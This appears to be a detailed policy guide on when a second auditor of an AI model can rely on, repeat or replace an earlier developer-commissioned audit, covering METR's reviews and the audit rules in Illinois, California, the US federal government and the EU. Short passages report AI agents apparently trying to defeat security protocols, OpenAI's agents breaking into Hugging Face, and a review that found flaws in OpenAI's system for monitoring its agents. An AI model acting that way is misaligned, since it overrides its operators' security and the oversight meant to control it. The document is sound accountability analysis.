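# Developer-Commissioned and Independent Audits of AI Models: When to Rely, Repeat or Replace

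## What the two kinds of audit are and how they can relate

In an audit of an AI model, a qualified party systematically gathers evidence about the model, the company that built it (the developer) and the developer's claims about it, so that others can judge whether those claims are accurate or whether the developer meets some standard. An audit is developer-commissioned if the developer chose, engaged or paid the outside body that does the work. It is independent if the auditor controls its own methods, judgement and published conclusions. The same audit can be both developer-commissioned and independent, or neither.

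As more outsiders examine AI models, auditors will more often find that someone has already examined the model they are auditing. They then have to judge the value of the earlier work and decide whether to accept it, check it, redo it or set it aside.

### Audits, evaluations and a developer's own tests

People in the field use the word "audit" loosely. In the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, one speaker said the audience had already heard two or perhaps three definitions that day, ranging from checks built into computer chips to reviews of corporate practice.

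*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful vocabulary so far. It defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises a model or the organisation running it. Verification means confirming whether one specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Assessment covers both. An audit is an assessment that ends in assurance that stated information is accurate or that the company meets the applicable standards.

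Suppose a team gives a model a set of hacking exercises and the model solves 60% of them. This is an evaluation, and its result is a measurement. The result alone does not show whether the developer was right to claim that the model gives attackers no material help. Before stating a conclusion about that claim, an auditor would check whether the exercises resembled real attacks, whether the team tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do, and whether the version tested is the one the public uses.

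*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post by Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. Buck finds it odd that so much writing on AI auditing, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, conflates the two, since they require different skills and perhaps different organisations. The distinction allows a second auditor to accept an earlier auditor's measurements but reject the reasoning built on them.

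Developers also test their own models, and do far more of this testing than anyone else. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says that internal teams usually assess a model's capabilities first and then its safeguards, and that outsiders may confirm or supplement either stage. Internal teams know the model best and have the most access to it, but they work for a company that wants to release it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on such teams to narrow the scope of their checks or sign off early. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* recounts a workshop where Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

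Auditors in older industries sort examinations by the examiner's relation to the thing examined:

- **First-party:** an organisation examines itself, as when a developer's safety team tests a model before release.
- **Second-party:** somebody with a stake in the product examines it, typically a customer, such as a bank that tries out a model before buying access.
- **Third-party:** a body that is neither the maker nor a customer does the work, such as a specialist nonprofit or a government institute.

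Some audits have features of both kinds. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) covers internal audit that a company runs in-house, shares with an outside firm or outsources entirely. An outsourced internal audit is still first-party in purpose, even though outsiders carry it out. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems as outsiders, but as commercial rivals they were not disinterested.

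### From informal pilots to published reviews

Much of the history involves METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests how far AI systems can act on their own. It first did this work in early 2023, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, when the team was still part of the Alignment Research Center. Many people took that work for an audit, and METR then published a clarification that it "should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude".

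METR gave several reasons for not calling its work an audit. The work took place under a nondisclosure agreement, so the team had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would bear on the decision to release the models, and the team lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs. OpenAI had conceded the last point in GPT-4's system card, the document a developer publishes to describe a model and its risks. The testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks), and they never had the version that OpenAI released, which had a longer context and was better at solving problems. METR called the exercises "informal pilots of what an audit might involve", or research collaborations. The conditions they lacked make a fair list of what an outside examination needs before anyone should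 call it an audit.

Outside assessments have since become routine for some developers. METR's *Featured Research* page listed 22 of them by October 2026, with one from 2023, three from 2024, eleven from 2025 and seven from 2026. The list covers one organisation's work and mixes capability tests with reviews of companies' arguments, so it measures growth in outside assessments generally rather than in audits specifically.

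The type of work has also changed. For its October 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) read unredacted drafts and published its own view of the company's case. It had been unable to do either with GPT-4. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four assurance levels, but maintain that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. In early 2026, METR ran a single pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

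Governments have also taken an interest in third-party evaluation. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued guidance for third-party evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, California has passed laws on evaluators, and a bill in Congress would require testing nationally.

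The supply of people who can do this work has not kept up with demand. Brundage and colleagues could name only a handful of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a small number of government agencies. These evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model, sometimes only days, and they have a fraction of the developers' staff and computing budget. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes growing demand with no suitable way to pay for it, and philanthropy that is too unpredictable to fill the gap. An auditor who repeats every earlier test therefore has less time to examine other models or other risks.

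Yet outside assessments are increasingly treated as evidence that a company can be trusted, and system cards cite them. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help developers win contracts, obtain insurance and defend themselves in court. They also warn of an "expectations gap" familiar from finance, where the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, although the auditor promised much less. The confusion over GPT-4 was an early case of that gap. Scarcity therefore gives a second auditor reason to rely on the first, but the weight that outsiders place on the result is a reason to check it.

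### Who ordered the audit, and who controlled it

An audit can be both commissioned and independent. "Commissioned" refers to who ordered and paid for it, while "independent" refers to who decided how to test, what the results meant and what the public would read.

An audit can count as commissioned even if the developer doesn't pay for it. METR takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. It marks 19 of the 22 assessments on its list as partnerships. These count as commissioned because METR depends on the developer for access, which the developer chose to give and can refuse next time.

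Both questions can take either answer, which gives four combinations.

The GPT-4 pilot is an example of testing that was commissioned and not independent, though METR correctly objects that it was not an audit. OpenAI selected the testers, decided which versions they saw and held them to confidentiality.

An audit can be both commissioned and independent. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that covered AI systems automating research and development. Anthropic took part willingly and supplied non-public material. METR still published its judgement that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, which a reviewer under Anthropic's control would have been unlikely to do. The staff survey behind the conclusion was too small and its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no".

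*Independent and not commissioned.* METR labels its three assessments of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen) "No company involvement". Both companies released these models for anyone to download, so METR didn't need permission to test them. However, an outsider in this position sees only what the public can see.

An audit can be neither developer-commissioned nor independent. Suppose the bank mentioned above hires a testing firm, gives it a fixed list of tests and forbids it to publish. The developer did not commission the audit, but the firm is not independent, because it controls neither the tests nor the publication of the results. The same could happen if a regulator ordered an audit, prescribed every test and edited the summary before release. Under a legal mandate, the developer no longer commissions the audit, but the mandate does not by itself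 make the auditor independent.

An auditor can also be independent in some respects but not in others. In 2026 Anthropic invited METR to study how fast its models were improving, and gave it internal data and interviews with staff from mid-August to late October. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier pace. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". He also wrote, "We redacted a lot", saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that the redactions removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and that METR acknowledged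 readers must trust its judgement more than is ideal.

By that account, METR controlled the judgement, but Anthropic controlled much of the information the public could use to check it. The four-company pilot did better on this point, since METR stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. A second auditor therefore has to ask separately whether the first audit was independent in its methods, judgement and publication, because a report called "independent" may be so in only one or two of these.

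### Four ways to treat an earlier audit

The earlier audit is the one that already exists when a second is planned, and the developer usually commissioned it. A safety claim is a specific statement by the developer that an audit can support or refute. For each safety claim, the second auditor can relate to the earlier audit in one of four ways. These are easiest to tell apart by imagining that the earlier audit later turns out to be wrong.

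| Relation | What the second auditor does | If the earlier audit was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full reliance | Accepts the finding and spends its effort elsewhere | The second conclusion falls with it |
| Reliance after checking a sample | Re-examines part of the earlier work and accepts the rest if that part holds up | The second conclusion is safe only where the sample could have exposed the error |
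| Overlap | Tests the same claim again, by the same or another method, and weighs both results | The second conclusion loses one of its two supports |
| Replacement | Sets the earlier audit aside and builds the conclusion on its own work | Nothing changes |

Checking a sample and overlapping are easy to confuse because both involve redoing something. A sample check tests whether the earlier auditor did its work properly. The second auditor might rescore some of the recorded conversations with the model and compare the scores. If they match, the scoring was sound, but this check would not reveal a badly chosen set of questions. When overlapping, the second auditor goes back to the model to test whether the claim itself is true. This can expose bad questions as well as bad scoring, but it costs more.

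An auditor can replace the evidence for a conclusion and still agree with the conclusion. METR's review of Anthropic's research-automation argument comes close to this kind of replacement, although METR was reviewing the developer's own assessment, not an audit. METR wrote that on Anthropic's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

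The second auditor can treat each claim differently, relying on the earlier audit for one, overlapping with it on another and replacing it on a third.

### Who brings the evidence, and who loses a tie

Any of these choices can lead to a dispute over proof. Lawyers divide the burden of proof into the burden of production, which is the duty to present evidence on a question, and the burden of persuasion, which is the risk of losing if the evidence leaves the question undecided.

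Suppose a tenant moves out of a flat and the landlord keeps £200 of her deposit for a burn on the kitchen worktop. They go to an adjudicator, who requires a landlord who keeps money to justify it. The landlord has the burden of production, which means he must produce some evidence, such as the move-in inventory and a photograph of the burn. If he produces nothing, he loses without the tenant having to respond. If he does produce the photograph, she would be wise to respond with a dated one of her own.

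Suppose the adjudicator looks at all the evidence and cannot tell whether the burn was there before the tenant arrived, but must still decide who gets the £200. The landlord also has the burden of persuasion, and he has not shown that the burn is new, so the tenant gets the money even though she has not shown that it is old.

The two burdens can fall on different people. A different rule could make the landlord produce the inventory, because he has it, and still have the tenant lose if the evidence is evenly balanced. The burdens can be divided the same way for audits. A developer usually holds the records of the audit it commissioned, which is a good reason to make it produce them. Deciding against the developer when two audits leave a safety claim unresolved needs a separate argument, about whether wrongly accepting the claim would do more harm than wrongly rejecting it.

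## Finding which audit rules apply

Before deciding what to do with an earlier audit, a second auditor has to know whether any law, official code or public pledge limits the choice. The rules are new and still changing. As of November 2026, Illinois has passed a law that will require the largest AI developers to have a yearly audit, and California has passed laws on who may act as an auditor. The European Union expects outside evaluation of the most capable models, and the US federal government relies on a voluntary pledge.

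Five questions make these regimes comparable:

1. Who orders the audit?
2. Who pays for it?
3. What must it cover?
4. Can an earlier audit count towards it?
5. Who must show that it does?

None of these regimes has a rule for when one audit replaces another. Several have clauses that come close, and a developer might cite one as if it were such a rule, so the exact wording is important.

### Illinois: a yearly audit of compliance

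The Illinois audit duty comes from Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), now the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* gives the date as July 7. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a "large frontier developer", whichever is later. A company qualifies if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

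Each year, such a developer must hire a third party to perform an independent audit. Although the state requires the audit, it is still developer-commissioned because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. To protect the auditor's judgement, the Act forbids either party from having a financial interest in the other and bans any payment that depends on the result.

The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means, roughly, the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.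 Under the Act's text, the audit does not cover the duties to report safety incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections, although the law firm Cooley describes it as covering compliance with the whole Act.

The developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, so an auditor could find full compliance and still say little about whether the model is safe. The audit may go further because Section 10 also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from the developer's models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. To check this, an auditor would have to ask what evidence the developer had for a published safety claim. How far auditors will take this is unknown, since the first audits are more than a year away.

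The auditor is entitled to see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. In its report, the auditor must describe its methods, the nature of the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest, all of which a later auditor would want to know. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

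The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The Act does not require anyone to keep the auditor's working papers, such as notes and test records. It also exempts working papers held by the state from freedom of information requests. If a different firm does the next year's audit, it may have only the report to work from.

The Act does not address whether an earlier audit can count towards the annual audit. Suppose that in March 2028 a developer hires a firm to test whether its new model helps people make biological weapons. The developer's transparency report must summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the annual auditor could use the firm's results as evidence that the developer followed its framework. But the test cannot replace the annual audit, because the firm did not examine compliance with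 section 10. A broader engagement that met every Illinois condition could satisfy both the Illinois duty and, for example, a voluntary pledge, since nothing in the Act forbids this.

Professional standards might fill part of the gap. The Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't name any. Financial auditing has rules on relying on other auditors' work.

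The Act also does not say who must show that an earlier audit was good enough. Only the Illinois Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to have the audit done. A first violation can cost the developer as much as $1 million, and any later one as much as $3 million. A developer that offered an older audit as its annual one would risk the Attorney General deciding that it was not good enough.

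### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to be audited

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), which passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026), creates a class of officially recognised auditors called independent verification organisations. Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) creates a register of AI auditors.

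Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), no company has to engage such an organisation or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or operating an AI model in the state. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, also calls the framework voluntary. Cooley notes that the earlier frontier AI laws in California and New York do not require audits either. A developer in California therefore decides whether to order an audit, and under the two new laws it pays for any audit it orders.

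Both laws define a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier draft of SB 813 defined it as an audit of whether the model itself met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security. Because of this change, a team that only measures how well a model can hack is probably not doing a covered audit, so the new rules on auditors would not apply to its work.

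The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for verification organisations. It must consider whether an applicant has the technical expertise and can reach conclusions free from the assessed company's control. A verification organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but not payment that depends on the result.

AB 1405 applies to every auditor who does covered audits, and from January 1, 2029, they must register before offering, selling or conducting one. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), includes two requirements that would help a second auditor. The audit report must describe its limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access or evidence. The auditor must also keep the documentation behind its results for at least 10 years. However, the report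 goes to the audited company, and the law does not require either the company or the auditor to show it to a later auditor.

A registered auditor may not do an audit that requires it to evaluate its own work. Its own work includes any system, control or assessment that it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the company. For example, if a developer hired a firm to design and run its biological-risk tests, that firm cannot do a later covered audit that has to judge whether those tests were adequate.

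It is less clear whether a firm that audited a developer last year may rely on its own findings this year. The findings are its own work, but relying on them may not be the same as evaluating them. A cautious developer would use a different firm wherever the second audit has to evaluate the first. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they comply with their own professional standards.

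SB 813 also has a clause on reusing earlier audits, in its section on how auditors qualify as verification organisations. The clause tells the agency to minimise duplicate work, as far as practicable, by accepting audits and reports prepared for "substantially similar requirements" if they also satisfy that section's requirements. An auditor that had already passed a similar review of its competence or conflicts of interest might reuse that review in its application. On its wording, the clause does not let a developer use an old audit of its model in place of a new one.

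### California's executive order and the expert report

Nine days after signing the two bills, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites incidents in which AI agents had apparently tried to defeat companies' security protocols. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the order moved some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year and contemplated placing verification organisations on site at frontier AI companies. The agency must therefore act by 2028 and 2029 at the latest. A governor's order can make the agency act sooner, but the ban on unregistered auditing starts in 2029 because the statute sets that date.

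The order also convened four experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Newsom released their recommendations on November 18, 2026. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they recommended that the state write baseline safety standards and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Such testing would go well beyond the existing definition of a covered audit, because testers would have to examine the models themselves, not only the company's controls.

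CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts also want the state to license auditors and to consider having officials assign evaluations to them, instead of letting developers hire them. Developers would apparently still pay, since another recommendation is a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. If officials assigned the evaluations, an earlier audit by a firm the developer chose would look quite different from the official one, even if both firms were equally competent.

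None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7, 2026, and may change or ignore the recommendations. Neither account of the report mentions a rule on whether an earlier audit could count towards the required testing.

### What an audit does for liability

A developer may commission an audit partly to protect itself if someone later sues over harm the model caused. California's legislators considered giving audits much weight in such cases but ended up giving them little.

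Early drafts of SB 813 would have had private bodies certify models. One version made certification an affirmative defence, so a developer could escape liability by showing that the model was certified when the injury occurred. A later version replaced this with a rebuttable presumption. If the developer showed that the model was certified, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators then dropped the presumption too.

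Under the enacted law, an audit performed under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A court can consider the audit alongside other evidence, but the law does not shift either burden of proof. Failing to follow one of those standards does not by itself make a developer liable.

Mondaq says an audit can help reduce liability, which is true if the audit is favourable and a court finds it persuasive. An unfavourable audit could increase it. Cooley warns developers that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, the right to keep certain communications with lawyers confidential. A developer that established privilege over an earlier audit might refuse to show it to a second auditor. If two audits of the same model reached court and disagreed, SB 813 would not rank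 the later audit above the earlier one, or an independent audit above one the developer commissioned.

In Illinois, a clean annual audit does not protect a developer from lawsuits. SB 315 gives injured people no new right to sue, but it leaves their rights under existing law unchanged.

A different Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have provided one. As introduced, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would have shielded a developer from liability for "critical harms" it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published and followed a safety protocol and published a transparency report. The bill defined critical harms as those involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It did not require an outside audit, and the developer's protocol only had to explain whether and how it would use third parties.

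The final status of SB 3444 is unclear. Cooley compares the state frontier AI laws and treats only SB 315 as the law in Illinois. SB 315 does not include the protection in SB 3444, so a developer should not count on that protection unless the legislature's records show that SB 3444 passed.

### The federal government: a pledge and a proposal

No federal rules currently require audits of frontier models. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the accord's commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

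The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A signatory that hires an auditor is commissioning its own audit, and no authority could rule on whether an earlier audit was enough to show that the company had kept its word. A second auditor can still hold the company to its public statement by checking whether the earlier work was an external audit or something less, such as a few days of testing.

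The FRONTIER Act is a proposed federal law, so for now it does not require anyone to order an audit or give legal standing to an audit that a developer already has. If a federal audit law passes, it could change what developers have to do in Illinois, because the Illinois Act allows some federal rules to take its place.

### The European Union: outside evaluation, with exceptions

The EU's AI Act applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that this category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Article 55 requires the provider, the company that places the model on the market, to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Article does not require the provider to use outside evaluators.

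The duty to use outside evaluators comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies choose whether to sign it, and Meta declined. Those that sign commit to having qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risks, in addition to doing their own evaluations. They appoint the evaluators and must give them adequate access, information, time and resources.

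The code allows two exceptions. One applies when a signatory looks for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call, and finds none. The signatory must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception reflects the shortage of evaluators, and it means that a signatory can comply with the code without any outside evaluation.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one for the risk in question. Broadly, the earlier model must have been through an adequate risk assessment, and the new one must not open up materially different ways of causing harm, score higher on relevant tests or have other known changes likely to raise the risk. The signatory must justify this claim in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Of the regimes here, this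 comes closest to letting earlier work count. But it excuses the signatory from a new outside evaluation because the models are similar, and nobody has to decide whether the earlier evaluation was good.

Under the AI Act, the provider must show that it complies. It may rely on the code to do so. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. So a provider that has not signed the code could offer a commissioned audit as part of its case, but it would have to explain why the audit was enough.

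The Commission can also investigate for itself. Under Article 91, it may make a provider hand over the documentation required by the Act and any further information it needs to assess compliance, which could include a commissioned audit report. If that information is insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It may also do so to investigate systemic risk across the EU, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts.

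The Commission may appoint experts for such an evaluation, but they must be independent of AI providers. It may also demand access to the model, including its source code. If a provider refuses access or supplies misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers began to apply in August 2026.

Article 92 allows a second evaluation when the first set of evidence is insufficient. But it does not define "insufficient" or require the Commission to disregard an earlier audit once it has begun its own evaluation. The Commission could keep the parts of the audit it trusts and test only what was missing.

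### When one regime accepts compliance with another

Some developers will say that they have already complied elsewhere. A few clauses allow that compliance to count, but each has conditions, and the clauses in force recognise other sets of rules, not individual audits.

Section 17 of the Illinois Act lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state's emergency management and homeland security agency has designated. The federal rule must require independent third-party audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms at least as strict as those in Illinois, and must match the Act in how it handles incident reporting and catastrophic risk. Once the agency has designated a rule, the developer declares to the agency that it will comply by following it. Illinois then treats the developer as compliant to the extent that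 it follows the federal rule, and treats any breach of that rule as a breach of the Illinois Act.

Only federal rules can qualify, so an audit under California law or an evaluation under the EU code would not. The White House Accord seems unlikely to qualify either, since a voluntary pledge does not require anyone to undergo an audit. The FRONTIER Act could qualify if Congress passed it with strict enough audit provisions. Even then, the developer could offer an existing audit only if it satisfied the federal law.

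SB 3444 would have been much more generous. A developer with a broadly similar safety protocol could have satisfied the bill's conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU code's safety requirements. It could also have made an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation, and certified to the Attorney General that it had done so. Or it could have complied with another state's substantially similar framework.

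The bill would also have waived its publication requirements for a new model if the developer foresaw no material difference in capabilities or critical risks between that model and one it had previously evaluated in a similar way. This resembles the EU's exception for similar models, but the earlier evaluation would have been the developer's own, and the developer would not have had to justify the comparison to a regulator.

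### Deciding what the rules leave open

No regime gives a test for when one audit can replace another, so the second auditor has to check separately whether the earlier audit meets a legal duty and whether it is good evidence. The biological-weapons test in the Illinois example could be excellent evidence without counting as the annual audit. Even an annual audit that met every Illinois condition could be weak evidence for a particular safety claim.

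To check whether an earlier audit satisfies a legal duty, the second auditor can compare it with each condition in the legal text, such as the auditor's independence, the period covered and the subject examined. If the earlier audit fails one condition, the developer needs further work to comply, however good the rest of the audit was. The regimes compared below contain almost no guidance on whether an earlier audit is good evidence, so the second auditor relies on its professional standards, the terms of the engagement and its own judgement to decide that.

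| Regime and status in November 2026 | Who orders the audit? | Who pays? | What must it cover? | Can an earlier audit count? | Who must show that it does? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315: enacted, audits from 2028 | The state, though the developer picks the auditor | The developer | Compliance with section 10 of the Act | No rule for a single audit; a designated federal regime can take the Act's place | No express rule; the developer must declare that it is using a federal regime |
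| California SB 813 and AB 1405: enacted, main deadlines 2028 and 2029 | Nobody has to; a developer may choose to | Usually the developer | Controls needed to comply with state law | No rule for audits of developers; auditors may reuse similar reviews when applying for recognition | No rule for developers; auditors must document their applications |
| California expert report: recommendations only | The state, perhaps assigning auditors itself | Apparently the developer | Models at every stage, against state standards | No rule reported | No rule reported |
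| White House Accord: signed, voluntary | The company, under its own pledge | No enforceable rule | Commitments include an external auditor, with no enforceable scope | No enforceable rule | No enforceable rule |
| FRONTIER Act: proposed | No duty in force | No rule in force | No rule in force | No rule in force | No rule in force |
| EU Code of Practice: in use, voluntary to sign | The signatory, under the code | The signatory provides the resources | Systemic risks from the model | Indirectly, if the new model is similarly safe or safer than one already assessed | The signatory |
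| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92: enforceable since August 2026 | The Commission | The Commission runs the evaluation | The provider's compliance, or systemic risk in the EU | It may be part of the information supplied; no rule on when it is enough | The provider must supply the information; the Commission judges whether it is sufficient |
| Illinois SB 3444: bill, final status unclear | Nobody | No rule | No outside audit required | The developer's own evaluation of a similar model could | The developer, with a certificate needed only for a federal agreement |

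## Checking who controlled the earlier audit

When judging an earlier audit as evidence, the second auditor should first find out who controlled it. A developer that chose what the first auditor saw, or cut parts of the report afterwards, can get a favourable audit without anyone lying.

The published report may not show who controlled the earlier audit. The second auditor should ask the developer for the agreement it signed with the earlier auditor, then ask the earlier auditor whether the audit followed it. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments are done under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, so the developer may refuse to share the agreement. If it does, the second auditor has to look in the report for signs of who had control.

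### Six questions about control

1. *Who chose the auditor?* If the developer did, it may have approached several firms and picked the most accommodating, and the chosen firm has a reason to stay welcome. A report may mention a "partnership" without explaining how it came about. The second auditor can ask which other firms the developer approached, and whether any of them finished an audit that never appeared.

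2. *Who paid?* A fee that depends on the result leaves little reason to trust the conclusion. A flat fee is a smaller problem, but it grows with the share of the auditor's income that comes from one client. Other professions typically draw the line at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers to work for. A warning sign is a funding statement that covers cash but omits free computing, shares or consulting work.

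3. *Who set the scope?* The scope is what the auditor was engaged to examine, and a developer can steer it towards its safest model or best-studied risk. One sign is a conclusion about "the company's models" after tests of a single model. Another is an exclusion with no reason given. Reliance is safer if the auditor could widen the scope when something odd turned up.

4. *Who granted access?* If the developer picked the documents and model versions, the auditor may not know whether they were typical. Phrases such as "the company informed us" show where the auditor took the developer's word. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers disclose that some of their non-public evidence came from other collaborations, and that they did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave such evidence out of its report. Too little time can be as limiting as too few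 documents. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside researchers who investigated had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

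5. *Who could speak to staff?* Staff can tell an auditor where practice differs from the written policy. They are less useful as a source if the developer picks the interviewees, sits in on the conversations or gives staff a reason to fear talking. A report with this weakness may have no list of interviews, or a list made up of managers.

6. *Who could delay, redact or stop publication?* This weakness may not show at all, because nobody outside sees a report that the developer stopped. In summer 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to look for holes in the system that monitors its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, as CNA reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and they could not independently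 disclose what it had redacted. Readers know about these terms only because METR and Redwood described them. Delay is easier to check, by comparing the dates of testing and publication. Here the gap was about ten weeks, though a gap alone doesn't show who caused it.

An audit can still be useful if the answer to one question is bad. How an auditor was selected and paid can affect every judgement it made, while limits on scope and access may affect only some safety claims. Suppose a developer hides its model's architecture (its internal design) from the auditor. This hardly weakens a finding that the model refuses to help make weapons, because the auditor can test that directly. But it could seriously weaken a finding that people can read the model's reasoning and catch a harmful plan, since the architecture may affect how much of that reasoning is readable.

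Published criticism of the developer, such as METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic, is a good sign that the auditor was free to report what it found. But it doesn't show whether other auditors, or METR on other occasions, had the same freedom.

### What each assurance level takes on trust

Even an auditor with full control of its own work has to take the developer's word for some things. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditor has to accept this way. The level describes how confident the auditor can be in its conclusion, so an audit at a high AAL could still conclude that a company's safeguards are poor.

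| Level | Typical work | What the auditor still takes on trust | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months testing one system, mostly from the outside, with a little non-public information | Most of what the company says about itself, including that it is not hiding anything | Achievable already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with partial access to the systems' internals, company records and staff from several departments | That the parts examined are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
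| AAL-3, high | Several years of oversight, with full access to all models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, including hardware tests and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

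After three weeks of outside testing, an AAL-1 auditor might report no evidence that a system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. A more skilled tester might still find that it does. An AAL-2 auditor would draw mainly on direct evidence. It could repeat a sample of the company's tests and check whether the company followed its release procedure, which would expose careless work or cherry-picked results. It could still miss a long-running effort to conceal something.

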